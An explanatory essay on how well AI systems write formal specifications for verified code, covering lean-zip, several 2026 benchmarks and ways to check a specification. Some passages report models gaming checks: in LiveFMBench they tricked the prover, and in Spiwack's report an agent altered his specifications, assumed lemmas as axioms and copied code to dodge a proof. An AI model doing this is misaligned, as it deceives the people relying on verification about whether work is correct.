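AI agents have rewritten the program many times to make it faster, and Lean checks the proof after each change. In one benchmark, the program compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, while a Rust program took 5.77 seconds and other libraries were faster than both. Nobody had to reread the whole program after each change, because the requirement stayed the same.

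But this requirement is weak on its own, because a program that leaves every file unchanged satisfies it without compressing anything. The developers also measure speed and file size, which would immediately expose such a program. The proof and the measurements work well together because the proof establishes that no file ever gets damaged, which is hard to test, while a benchmark can easily show whether files get smaller.

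A specification tends to be much simpler than the code when it is easier to recognize a right answer than to find one. This is true of sorting, compression and many scheduling problems, where anyone can check that no two meetings use the same room at the same time. It can also be true when an old program defines the right answer and the new one only has to be faster. Krentsel and colleagues note that the old program determines many details nobody wrote down, though it may also contain bugs that the new version must reproduce.

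The advantage shrinks when the desired behavior is a long list of cases. Income tax rules contain hundreds of exceptions, and a full specification would have to include them all. It might be about as long as the program and would change whenever the law did. A tax expert might also find it harder to read than ordinary code. De Millo and colleagues' complaints about complexity and change apply fully to such software.

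A partial specification may still be worthwhile. Lorica gives two examples for a payment system: money never disappears during a transfer, and no one gets charged twice for the same transaction. Each is short enough for a manager to understand and will probably outlast many versions of the software. If every acceptable program has both properties, requiring them excludes only bad programs. The certificate covers only these two properties, so people have to check the rest of the system in other ways.

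## How often AI-written specifications miss the request

People who want certified code from an AI usually describe it in English, so the AI has to write the specification as well as the program. In 2026 several research groups measured how often it gets the specification right. They all used tasks with a known right answer but checked the specifications in different ways. They reported success rates from about 20% to almost 99%.

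The easiest check is whether a specification is well-formed. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write specifications in Lean using four set-ups. On the 189 tasks of VERINA, an earlier benchmark, the specifications were well-formed 85% to 96% of the time, depending on the set-up. Passing this check is very weak evidence that a specification is right, because Lean would accept "the output is 0" for any function that returns a number.

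### Trying out right and wrong answers

A better check is to try the specification on cases with known answers. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website. (This is not the Agarwal who led the work on IDS.) For each problem, an AI agent wrote a precondition and an output condition for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs.

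Suppose the problem is to find the first position of a number in a sorted list. Positions count from 0, and the answer is −1 if the number isn't there. The specification then has to handle four kinds of test case:

| Test case | Example | Right verdict | Effect of the wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid input | Look for 20 in 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | Accept | A certified program may do anything on this input |
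| Invalid input | Look for 2 in 3, 2, 3, which is not sorted | Reject | The program must handle inputs that the problem excludes |
| Right output | Look for 24 in 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 and answer −1 | Accept | Some correct programs have no proof |
| Wrong output | Look for 20 in 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 and answer 3 | Reject | A wrong program can have a valid proof |

The benchmark counts all four wrong verdicts as mistakes, although accepting an invalid input or rejecting a correct output usually only wastes effort.

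A specification often contains phrases such as "for every position *i*", which a computer can't run directly, so Verus first tries to prove that the specification accepts or rejects the test case. If it can't prove either, another tool turns the specification into ordinary Rust code, with a loop for each "for every", and runs it.

Many of the test cases come from real mistakes on Codeforces, where contestants can "hack" a rival's program by finding an input that it gets wrong. The site records the wrong output. Some hackers submit inputs that break the problem's rules, and these serve as invalid test inputs. Each problem has about 234 test cases on average.

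The agents had 75 minutes and $2.50 per problem, and a specification had to pass every test to count as a success. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3 Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. These three models are now outdated. Three open models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%, partly because many of their specifications didn't compile.

While working, the agents could see three of the test cases, all of which a correct specification should accept. If the final tests had also contained only cases of this kind, GPT-5.3 Codex would have scored 76.6%. About a quarter of its specifications that passed those tests also accepted something they should have rejected.

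In one problem, the program must split a range of whole numbers into pairs whose two numbers have no common factor greater than 1. GPT-5.3 Codex's specification required only that the two numbers in a pair not both be even. For the numbers from 3 to 6, it accepted the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 6), although 3 and 6 are both divisible by 3.

Another problem is to choose four sticks that form a rectangle as close to a square as possible. GPT-5.3 Codex defined a comparison between two rectangles but never used it in the output condition, so its specification accepted a 9 by 15 rectangle when four sticks of length 1 were available. The specification from the open model Kimi K2.6 required only two pairs of equal lengths, so it accepted four sticks of length 0.

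GPT-5.3 Codex could often solve problems that it had specified wrongly. Agarwal and colleagues asked it to write ordinary Python programs for 187 such problems, and it solved 153. One possible reason is that a program for the stick problem, for example, only has to find a good rectangle, while the specification has to rule out every worse one.

Results on individual problems also varied between runs. GPT-5.3 Codex scored between 56% and 58% on each of three full runs of the benchmark, but it solved 76% of the problems at least once and only 35% all three times.

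Tests can miss mistakes, so the real success rates may be lower. Most of the faulty specifications would have failed within the first few dozen tests, which suggests that more tests of the same kind would change little.

A specification's score also depends on which parts of it the tests cover. As an example, Nair and colleagues wrote a specification by hand that correctly classified every output in its tests, but its precondition excluded all the required inputs. VERINA's usual score is based only on the outputs, so this specification would get full marks. Nobody knows how often models make this mistake.

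### Comparing with a human-written specification

The benchmark *Clever* checks AI-written specifications with proofs of equivalence, which cover every input, unlike a set of tests. It has 161 short programming tasks in Lean, each with an English description and a human-written specification. The model writes its own specification from the description, then has to prove it equivalent to the human-written one. In the original experiments, which gave the models ten minutes, the best result was 3 out of 161.

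*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reran the benchmark with newer agents. When an agent couldn't prove the equivalence, it had to explain why. The table shows the results for Claude Code running Opus 4.6. "Arguably valid" means the agent concluded that the specification was a reasonable reading of the description.

| Run | Arguably valid | Proved equivalent |
|---|---|---|
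| Short prompt | 147 (91.3%) | 59 (36.6%) |
| Prompt with guidelines | 157 (97.5%) | 56 (34.8%) |
| At least one success in three runs | 159 (98.8%) | 67 (41.6%) |

Most of the gap between the two columns comes from errors in the human-written specifications. The agents found arguable mistakes in 80 of the 161, and the benchmark's authors reviewed and accepted all of these findings. An 81st task relies on a faulty helper function. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, which worked separately from Claude, flagged 77 of these 81 tasks between them.

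Many of the mistakes come from how Lean interprets formulas. Fifteen specifications used "and" where they needed "if … then". For example, a specification for square roots might read "*n* is not negative and *z* is its integer square root". No program can satisfy this for every integer, because when *n* = −1 it is false whatever *z* is. The correct version is "if *n* is not negative, then *z* is its integer square root". Another 12 specifications had missing parentheses that changed their meaning, and 21 were based on a misreading of the description.

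One task, which involves the Collatz sequence, is impossible for a different reason. Proving the program correct would essentially require proving the Collatz conjecture.

Even without such errors, a specification may fail the comparison because the description is ambiguous. One task requires dates in the form mm-dd-yyyy but doesn't make clear whether 3-5-2026 is acceptable. Of the 80 tasks with no known error in the reference, Claude proved equivalence for 65. On 13 others, its specifications reflected different but defensible readings, and it failed on the last two.

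Asking for several readings of each request did not help much. For 105 tasks without a proof of equivalence, Claude wrote 290 candidate specifications meant to cover every reasonable reading. Only 15 of them, for 11 tasks, matched the reference.

Sosso and colleagues also found a flaw in the definition of equivalence. Two specifications are equivalent if every program that satisfies one also satisfies the other. For example, one specification might require a whole number whose square is −1, and another a whole number larger than itself. No program satisfies either, so by this definition they are equivalent. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind. Comparing the specifications separately for each input and output would not help in this example, because both reject every output. Requiring a program that satisfies each specification would help.

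So 41.6% is too low, and 98.8% is probably too high, as a measure of how often users would get what they asked for. The higher figure gives the model three chances and relies on the agent's own judgment. The benchmark's creators confirmed the errors in their references, but not that the new specifications were valid. Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's work and found its reasoning sound, but some faults in its specifications emerged only when it later tried to prove programs correct. Even a defensible reading of a request may differ from what the user meant.

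Claude wrote programs for the 81 tasks with flawed reference specifications and proved 34 of the programs correct against those specifications. It succeeded on 13 of the 17 tasks where the error was of a kind that weakens a specification, but on only 21 of the other 64. This fits the earlier argument about why weak specifications survive.

Some researchers measure how similar two specifications look instead of proving them equivalent. This is unreliable, because "*z* ≥ *x*" and "not (*z* < *x*)" look different but mean the same for whole numbers, while changing "≥" to ">" may alter the meaning despite looking similar. Nair and colleagues also found that their similarity tool worked on only some of the tasks. One set-up ranked second of four on average similarity, but last when they compared only the 32 tasks on which the tool worked for all four set-ups.

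### Real software issues

Contest problems and short exercises come with fairly precise descriptions. Bug reports are often vaguer, and the fix has to fit into a large existing program. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) studied 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. Developers had already fixed these issues, so each had a known right answer.

In one issue, the plotting library Matplotlib cut off part of a histogram. A correct specification for the fix requires a box that contains every point of the plot and has a point on each of its four sides. Without the second condition, a program could satisfy the specification by returning a box so large that the plot looks tiny inside it.

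In the main test of specification writing, Claude Opus 4.8 received the issue and the existing code, but not the fix. It had to write a specification and a program verified to meet it. Three language-model auditors then looked for faults. They could run other programs through the verifier and test the specification's assumptions on the real code. A specification passed if at least two auditors accepted it on all five requirements in the table. Ma and colleagues repeated the experiment with three verifiers.

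| Requirement | Failed with Nagini | Failed with Velvet | Failed with Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The precondition admits every legitimate input | 5.0% | 3.6% | 0.8% |
| The intended behavior satisfies the specification | 11.2% | 12.4% | 15.6% |
| No faulty version of the functions it covers satisfies it | 5.6% | 2.8% | 3.4% |
| Its assumptions about existing functions are true | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
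| It covers all the behavior that the issue requires | 52.2% | 38.0% | 37.2% |

On average, 56% of the specifications passed: 46.0% with Nagini, 60.0% with Velvet and 61.4% with Lean. By far the most common fault was leaving out part of the required behavior. Suppose an issue requires a program to keep the time zone of dates both when it saves them and when it loads them. If the specification describes saving correctly but omits loading, a program can satisfy it and still lose the time zone when it loads the file.

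The omissions are striking because most of the fixes were small. The median fix added four lines and removed two.

Language models can misjudge the specifications they audit. In the Codeforces study, Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3 Codex to judge its own specifications. It approved 49 of the 191 that had failed a test and rejected 26 of the 336 that had passed them all. The study of real issues had a more thorough audit, with three auditors that could run experiments, but Ma and colleagues still describe the verdicts as evidence rather than proof.

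They also measured whether specifications help an agent fix the issue. Without one, Opus 4.8's fix passed the project's hidden tests in 85.0% of cases. When the model first wrote its own formal specification, the rate barely changed (83.8% to 85.6%). A correct specification raised it to between 94.0% and 96.2%. Part of this gain came from learning which functions to change, but that information alone raised the rate only to 88.2%.

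Requiring a proof didn't expose the bad specifications. The success rate stayed between 84.0% and 85.4% even when the agent also had to prove that its program met the specification it had written. Yet about half of the specifications for resolved issues failed the audit, as did 92% of those for unresolved issues. Bad specifications may have caused some of the failed fixes, but difficult issues could also explain both the bad specifications and the failures.

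The hidden tests missed differences too, so proof can still help here. Auditors compared the fixes written without a specification with the developers' own and searched for inputs on which they behaved differently. Only 58.2% of the issues had a fix that passed the tests and showed no difference in this search. Some of the differences may be harmless, since an issue can have more than one acceptable fix.

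### When the model must use its own specification

Many benchmarks test specification writing and programming separately. A model may write a poor specification in one test and then receive a correct one for the next, so its mistakes don't carry over. In *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026) made each model use its own specification throughout. Their benchmark, VeriCodeBench, has 100 tasks each in C, Java, Rust and Python.

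The model starts with an English description and the function's name and data types. It writes a specification and then a program, and a verifier checks the program against that specification. The evaluation also checks whether the specification covers a list of requirements that people prepared in advance. A task counts as a success only if the program passes the verifier and the specification covers the whole list.

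The coverage check relies on logical consequence, so the wording doesn't have to match. If one requirement is that the output is sorted, the model's conditions on the output must imply that it is sorted. The direction is reversed for preconditions. If the function should work for every non-empty list, then "the list is not empty" must imply the model's precondition. A precondition of "the list has at least three elements" would fail, because it excludes lists with one or two elements.

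This check can be too harsh, because the solver may fail to recognize a requirement written in an unusual form. It can also be too lenient, since it misses anything the people who prepared the list forgot. And it does not rule out output conditions that are stricter than necessary.

Across four models, 71.0% of the programs verified, but only 44.1% of the tasks were full successes. In other words, about 38% of the verified programs had a specification that did not cover everything on the list. Claude Sonnet 5 did best, with large differences between languages:

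| Language | Programs verified, out of 100 | Also covered every requirement |
|---|---|---|
| C | 73 | 30 |
| Java | 90 | 65 |
| Rust | 96 | 68 |
| Python | 79 | 76 |

In C, a specification often has to cover both the result and memory, such as which data the function may change and whether two pointers may overlap. This probably explains some of the omissions in C specifications.

Qian and colleagues tried to reduce the omissions by having the model first list the individual requirements, then translate them into logic and check the result. Average coverage rose from 71.6% to 77.6%, but the share of programs that verified fell from 71.0% to 65.6%, because more complete specifications are generally harder to satisfy. The overall success rate therefore rose only slightly, from 44.1% to 45.6%. Letting the models repair their programs after failed proofs raised the rate to 49.1%.

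Repair can't add a missing requirement. On the C tasks, it raised the number of DeepSeek V3.2 programs that passed the verifier from 34 to 60, but full successes rose only from 8 to 11. Most of the extra proofs were for incomplete specifications.

### Errors in proof hints

Researchers sometimes use "specification" for everything a person adds to a program so that a verifier can check it, including loop invariants, as Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) do in *LiveFMBench*. They gave 15 open models C programs that each contained a property to prove, and the models had to add the preconditions, output conditions and invariants that the proof needed. Of the benchmark's 630 programs, 360 come from a 2025 verification competition, so the models are less likely to have seen those in training.

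Wrong loop invariants were the most common error. They differ from the omissions described above because the program and the property already exist, so the model does not have to work out what a user wants. A false invariant also normally just makes the proof fail.

In some of the apparent successes, the models had tricked the prover or ignored constraints in the surrounding code. Measured accuracy fell by about 20% when Xu and colleagues excluded these cases.

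People and models also tend to make different mistakes. The human-written references in *Clever* failed mostly because of how their writers expressed the idea in Lean. Claude rarely had that problem, and its faulty specifications more often omitted a condition or misstated what the function should do. Guidelines on which conditions to include reduced the number of faulty specifications, as identified by Claude itself, from 10 per run to 2.

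### Why the figures differ

The table shows the result of the best model in each of the main studies, with one attempt per task.

| Study | Tasks | What counted as success | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | 581 contest problems | Passing every test | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% |
| Sosso and colleagues | 161 short functions | An arguably valid reading | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.5% |
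| Sosso and colleagues | The same 161 functions | Equivalence to the reference | Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.8% |
| Ma and colleagues | 500 real issues | Passing the audit | Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% to 61.4% |
| Qian and colleagues | 400 functions in four languages | Verified program and full coverage | Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% |

The 97.5% and 34.8% figures come from using different methods to check the same specifications, written by the same model in the same run.

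Success also depends on the task. Opus 4.6 produced an arguably valid specification for nearly all the short functions, but passed the tests on only about half of the contest problems. The comparison isn't exact, because the contest study also used another language, a limited budget and a stricter check. But contest problems have more rules about inputs and outputs, and a specification can omit any of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 90% on the easiest contest problems to 50% on the hardest.

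Newer models probably do better on the same tasks. But nearly half of the specifications Opus 4.8 wrote for real issues failed the audit, even though it is newer than Opus 4.6. Progress on short exercises may therefore be weak evidence of progress on large programs, where someone first has to determine how much of the program a request affects.

None of these studies had people and models write specifications for the same tasks under the same conditions, so they don't show that people would do better. Half of the reference specifications in *Clever* were wrong, even though people wrote them to serve as the right answers.

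The results agree more closely that a successful proof is weak evidence of a good specification. In VeriCodeBench, more than a third of the verified programs had incomplete specifications. On the real issues, requiring a proof barely changed the success rate, although about half of the specifications for resolved issues were faulty. A user who knew only that the verifier had accepted a program could not have told whether its specification was good.

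## Confirming a specification when there is no answer key

The researchers who evaluated AI-written specifications could count mistakes because every task had a known right answer. Someone who asks an AI for a new program has no such answer to compare the specification with. As Lahiri points out, only the user can decide whether a specification is right.

People can still look for mistakes in a formal specification when there is no answer key. They can ask the user about examples, translate the specification into ordinary language, or have a prover search it for common faults.

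### Asking about the right examples

Most people find it easier to judge an example than a formula. But many examples can't show which reading of a request the user meant, because every plausible reading gives the same output. Interactive formalization searches for examples on which the readings differ and presents them to the user to judge.

Suppose someone asks for the elements that two lists share, and an AI writes three candidate specifications:

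- **A:** list each shared element once.
- **B:** list each shared element as often as it occurs in both lists.
- **C:** keep every element of the first list that also occurs in the second.

| First list | Second list | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| 1, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 3 | 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 |

Asking the user about the top row would waste their time, because all three specifications give the same output there. The middle row separates A from the other two. The bottom row separates all three, so a user can choose a specification by picking the right output in that row, without having to read the specifications.

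TiCoder, a system Lahiri helped to develop, does this with candidate programs instead of candidate specifications. A language model writes several programs and some tests, and each test pairs an input with a proposed output. TiCoder prioritizes tests on which the programs disagree. The user answers "yes", "no" or "undefined" to each, and TiCoder discards the programs that conflict with an approved test. In the worst case, a yes-or-no answer rules out no more than half the candidates, so telling eight readings apart may take three questions.

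*LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) studied how TiCoder affected Python developers' accuracy, speed and mental effort when they judged AI-written code. Lahiri reports that the 15 professional developers judged the code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% without it. They also found the work less demanding with TiCoder, and most preferred using it. The study was small, used benchmark problems, and had developers judge programs rather than formal specifications. Still, a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

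The method can't find a mistake that all the candidates share. For instance, if specifications A, B and C all keep the order of the first list but the user wants the result sorted, none of the questions will reveal the mistake. More varied candidates would help, but Lahiri notes that generating them takes a lot of computation for large programs.

The user also has to recognize the right output. That is easy for two short lists, but few people could tell by looking whether a program has correctly estimated the risk of a share portfolio.

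### Reading the specification back

Another approach is to translate the formula into plain language and ask whether it describes what the user wants. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura (2026) suggests that AI could explain specifications to people who can't read them.

The explanation has to match the formula, though, and a language model may instead describe what the formula was supposed to mean. For example, it might summarize the faulty specification of shared elements from earlier as "the result contains the shared elements, without repeats". The user would then approve the specification, even though the formula also accepts an empty list.

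Translation by fixed rules avoids most of this danger. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents such a translator for Python programs. "Literate programming" is Donald Knuth's term for writing code together with an explanation for human readers. The translator turns each part of the program into an English-like sentence, such as "For each document in document_collection, extract keywords from document". Some parts, such as calls to library functions, have no readable fixed translation, so a language model writes a short phrase for them.

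Few users would check a long translation line by line, so a language model links its lines to the requirements in the original request. A requirement with no matching line may be missing from the program, and any leftover line may be something nobody asked for. The system highlights the suspicious lines and asks the user about them. After the user approves the description, a tool searches for inputs that violate its stated properties, but only up to a limit, so this check is weaker than a proof.

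Before testing the system, Yuan and colleagues examined 394 bugs in programs written by two models. People could recognize 325 of them from the plain-language description alone. Nearly half of these came from gaps in the request, which the models had filled with plausible guesses. For example, a model might filter out records that the user expected to keep.

The share of programs that passed all their tests rose from 28.7–73.2% to 65.4–93.5%, depending on the model and the benchmark. However, the "users" in this experiment were language models. They could respond only to what the system showed them, but they had the reference solution, which real users lack.

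Yuan and colleagues also tested the system with eight people, half of whom had little programming experience. Each person did eight tasks, two with each of four methods. Their success rate with the new system fell between the simulated users' rates for the two models, which is encouraging but based on only 16 attempts.

The questions take time. With GPT-5.4, the system asked about 9 questions per ordinary task and 86 per task in a set based on finance papers. More than half of them led to a change in the code. The links to the request seem to matter a lot, because without them GPT-5.4's success rate on the harder ordinary tasks fell from 91.9% to 72.3%.

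A requirement missing from both the request and the program produces no line to ask about. In one task, the program had to delete certain files and log their names. The hidden tests also required a particular Python logging tool, but the request didn't mention it and the system had no good way to discover it was needed. Yuan and colleagues did not separately test whether the translations were faithful, since fixed rules produce most of the text. They also translated programs rather than formal specifications, which are often shorter and so might take less effort to read back.

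### Probing the formula

A prover can find some mistakes without asking anyone. Consider a program that receives a list of film lengths and the number of minutes available, *b*. It must return the position *k* of the longest film that fits:

1. Precondition: at least one film lasts at most *b* minutes.
2. Film *k* lasts at most *b* minutes.
3. Every film longer than film *k* lasts more than *b* minutes.

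**Can any input meet the precondition?** The theorem to prove is that such an input exists, so one example is enough, such as a list with one 90-minute film and *b* = 120. If the precondition contradicts itself, no example exists and the proof fails.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a real mistake that this probe would catch. Researchers gave an AI translator the false claim "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51". (The right answer is 45.) The translator declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, since 3¹ is 3 and 3² is 9, so the assumption became impossible and the false claim became provable. All the specially trained translators in that study made silent corrections of this kind, and those best at translating correct statements did so most.

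One witness can't show that the precondition is wide enough. The precondition "the list contains exactly one film, and it lasts 90 minutes" has a witness but excludes almost every list. A better test also checks whether the precondition accepts inputs that the user expects to encounter.

**Is the output unique?** The prover tries to show that if *z* and *z*′ are both acceptable outputs for the same allowed input, then *z* = *z*′. This is false for the film program, which may return either position if two films last 90 minutes. The user may not care which position it returns. If they do, for example because they want the film that comes first in the list, the specification needs a fourth line.

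A more technical case comes from ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), a blog post about a Lean program that decompresses files in the Zstandard format. The program builds a table in which each row contains a symbol and a range of rows that can come next. Language models took about 20 minutes to prove four properties of this table:

- It has the right number of rows.
- Each symbol has the right number of rows.
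- Every step leads to a row that exists.
- For each symbol in use and each possible next row, exactly one of the symbol's rows leads there.

In a table with rows 0 to 15, for example, the five rows for the symbol B might lead to rows 0–1, 2–3, 4–7, 8–11 and 12–15. These ranges cover every row exactly once.

This specification is demanding, but more than one table satisfies it. If we swap two different rows, all four properties remain true, because none depends on a row's position. But the decompressor looks up rows by position, so with the swapped table it would misread files made by other programs. The four properties were meant to cover only what fast decompression relies on. The programmer also tested the function against three sample tables from the Zstandard standard, and those tests would probably expose such a swap.

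**Does the specification reject a damaged program?** Suppose the film program returns −1 when no film fits. If we change −1 to 0, it recommends the first film even though it's too long. The altered program still satisfies the specification, because the precondition requires that at least one film fits. If users will sometimes have only 20 minutes, the precondition is too narrow, and neither of the other probes would reveal this.

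A different change makes the program return the shortest film that fits. With films of 90 and 110 minutes and *b* = 120, it returns the 90-minute film, which violates line 3.

If a specification allows only one output for each input that meets the precondition, any change to the program that alters one of those outputs violates the specification. Altering the program is therefore most useful when the specification deliberately allows more than one output, or when the program might receive inputs that don't meet the precondition.

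Lahiri describes a version that doesn't need a program. It takes an input with its correct output, changes the output, and checks whether the specification rejects the changed output. When researchers applied such tests to specifications that people had labeled for quality, they found three wrong labels and two specifications with contradictions caused by copying and pasting. The tests need some correct outputs, which could come from a user's answers to TiCoder. The changes should resemble mistakes that people or AIs make, because even a weak specification may reject an absurd output.

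A specification can pass all these probes and still describe the wrong task. If the AI misunderstood the request and specified the shortest film instead of the longest, some input would still satisfy the precondition, the output would be unique apart from ties, and the specification would reject most damaged programs.

### Using a simple program as the specification

De Moura suggests another way to make a specification easier to judge. The user and the AI first write a slow program that is obviously correct. The AI then writes a fast one and proves that both always give the same output. For sorting, the slow program could repeatedly remove the smallest number from the list. A user who can't read logical formulas can at least run the slow program on their own data.

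The fast program must then match the slow one's output in every detail, including details nobody cares about. If the slow film program happens to return the last of several equally long films, the fast one must too. The slow program can also be wrong, although mistakes should be easier to find in simple code.

Sometimes an existing system serves as the answer key, and the AI has to describe it formally. Tolmach and Klaus report that researchers asked Claude for a formal model of how the database Etcd keeps its copies in agreement. Claude returned essentially the textbook version of the method, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Such descriptions by leading models scored almost 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the real code.

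They recommend running the formal model and the original program on the same generated inputs and comparing the results. This is an easy way to catch some of the differences, but it can't prove that the two agree.

### Properties that many programs share

Some requirements change little from one program to the next. Examples are the no-crash theorems about open-source libraries and the round-trip property, which requires that undoing an operation restores the original data. People can review such a property once and reuse it, so there are fewer new formulas to get wrong.

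The original theorem for the compression program lean-zip covers every compression level and all data smaller than 1,024³ bytes (about 1.07 billion). De Moura explains that the size limit is a by-product of how Claude built the proof, using "fuel", a counter that limits how many steps a function may take. Claude picked a limit large enough to finish the proof. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (CC, 2026) quotes a later theorem, for the compressed format inside zlib files, that lets the caller choose the limit.

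As mentioned earlier, a program that compresses nothing also has the round-trip property. If compress(*x*) = *x* and decompress(*y*) = *y*, then

decompress(compress(*x*)) = decompress(*x*) = *x*.

Adding the requirement "the compressed file is always shorter than the original" would make the specification impossible to satisfy. There are 8 possible files of 3 bits but only 7 shorter ones, counting the empty file. If a program shortened all 8, two of them would have the same compressed version, and the decompressor could not restore both. The same argument works for any length, because there are 2ⁿ files of *n* bits and only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones.

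A workable size requirement has to be about particular files. For example:

A file made of *n* copies of the same byte compresses to at most *n*/100 + 100 bytes.

For *n* = 10,000 the limit is 200 bytes, so the requirement rules out a program that returns the file unchanged. (It would have to exclude zlib's level 0, which deliberately leaves data uncompressed.) But a program could still meet it by compressing only these repetitive files and returning all others unchanged. A stronger requirement is that the output is never longer than that of a simple reference compressor, which again uses de Moura's idea of specifying one program with another.

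*DEFLATE Compressed Data Format Specification* (Deutsch, 1996), the official standard for lean-zip's compression format, sets a more ambitious goal, which is to compress about as well as the best general-purpose methods then available. This goal is sensible but would be hard to turn into a theorem, because it depends on what other methods exist.

The round-trip property also doesn't guarantee that other software can open the files. A compressor could add 1 to every byte after compressing a file, and its decompressor could subtract 1 before decompressing it. The pair would restore every file, but no standard program could read the compressed version. The standard's compliance rules, which Project Nayuki reproduces, require a compressor to produce files that conform to the format. This rules out the added 1s but not a program that compresses nothing, because the format allows uncompressed blocks.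 A good specification therefore needs a requirement about size as well as one about the format.

To prove conformity, someone has to formalize the standard. Senjak (2018) did this for the same format in a doctoral thesis, using Coq. The thesis also includes a compressor with a proof that decompressing its output restores the original data, which Senjak believed was the first of its kind.

Even a good property protects only the code it covers. When kirancodes had an AI agent run about 106 million random tests on lean-zip, it found no memory errors in the Lean code. But a 156-byte ZIP file that listed its contents as several exabytes could crash the program, which tried to reserve that much memory. The crash happened in the code that opens ZIP archives, and nobody had proved any theorems about that code.

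### Is specification the new bottleneck?

De Moura expects specification to become the core of software engineering, with people spending more time deciding what programs must do while AI writes the code and the proofs. He thinks specifications are usually easier to write than fast programs, and that trying to prove them exposes wrong assumptions.

His main evidence is lean-zip, which he calls an unexpected success for a general-purpose AI with little human guidance. He acknowledges that a compression format with a clear written standard is simpler than a database or a distributed system. His point about exposing wrong assumptions is only partly right, because a weak specification makes the proof easier.

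De Moura has a stake in this future. He created Lean, is chief architect of the organization that develops it, and is a vice president at Amazon's cloud company, AWS (Lorica, 2026, *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*). AWS uses Lean to verify some of its own software.

Tolmach and Klaus of Runtime Verification, a company that verifies software for clients, also argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes specification, modeling and the choice of assumptions. Their example is a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before proving anything, somebody has to decide whether the theorem should be about memory errors, the order of items or whether the queue can get stuck, and whether to assume the computer can run out of memory.

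Their view draws on work for the Ethereum Foundation. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, describe how software translates cryptographic code into Lean and AI systems then prove it correct. The mathematical specifications come from separate libraries, so the AI does not choose what to prove. Few other kinds of software have such precise mathematical definitions to start from.

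Runtime Verification sells verification, so it benefits if customers believe that specifications need experts. In *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof*, it also says it plans to join a funded program to verify the messaging app Signal. However, the studies of AI-written specifications support the company's claim that specification is difficult, and Tolmach and Klaus don't dismiss less demanding uses of AI. They welcome a report that Claude, asked to formalize some of Anthropic's own software, produced 16 fixes for bugs, but they object to treating such a result as proof that the software is correct.

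In *Are we formal proofs yet?*, Spiwack (2026) is more doubtful. Spiwack, of the software consultancy Tweag, wrote the specifications for a small SAT solver in Rocq and let an AI agent write nearly all the code and proofs. A SAT solver determines whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. This was much faster than writing the program and its proofs by hand, but he thinks he would have finished sooner if he had written just the program.

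The solver's specification was simple, but the proof needed an invariant of about 50 lines, and Spiwack forgot parts of it. The agent then spent a long time trying to prove a false statement. It sometimes helped by producing counterexamples, but it also changed his specifications and assumed lemmas as axioms. Once it copied the whole program to avoid proving that a revision was correct. He recommends keeping the important statements separate from the proofs, so that any change to them is easy to notice.

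He also found that he still had to read the code, because his specifications did not cover its efficiency. By his rough estimate, the proofs cost about a hundred times as much to generate as the program.

Spiwack admits that this was one person's experience with one small program, and he didn't write a second version by hand to compare. Part of the delay came from his decision to write every specification himself, though an AI can safely propose internal invariants because a false one normally makes the proof fail. His complaint about efficiency is harder to answer, but speed tests can help. Like the others, he has a commercial interest, and he mentions his own "services to peddle" when he says that specifications require expertise.

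*The Specification Spectrum*, an article from Imperial College London, argues that proving an AI-written system completely correct requires a complete and flawless specification, which may be unrealistic for messy real-world software. People can still prove some of a system's properties, as the lean-zip project did, but they then need other ways to check the rest.

Whether a specification is worth the effort probably depends on how often people reuse it. CC counts about 653 accepted changes to lean-zip in two months, and the same short round-trip requirement could protect the program through all of them. Spiwack's comparison covers only the first version of his solver, but he found that agents were good at repairing proofs after a change, so the effort might be more worthwhile for a program that people maintain for years.
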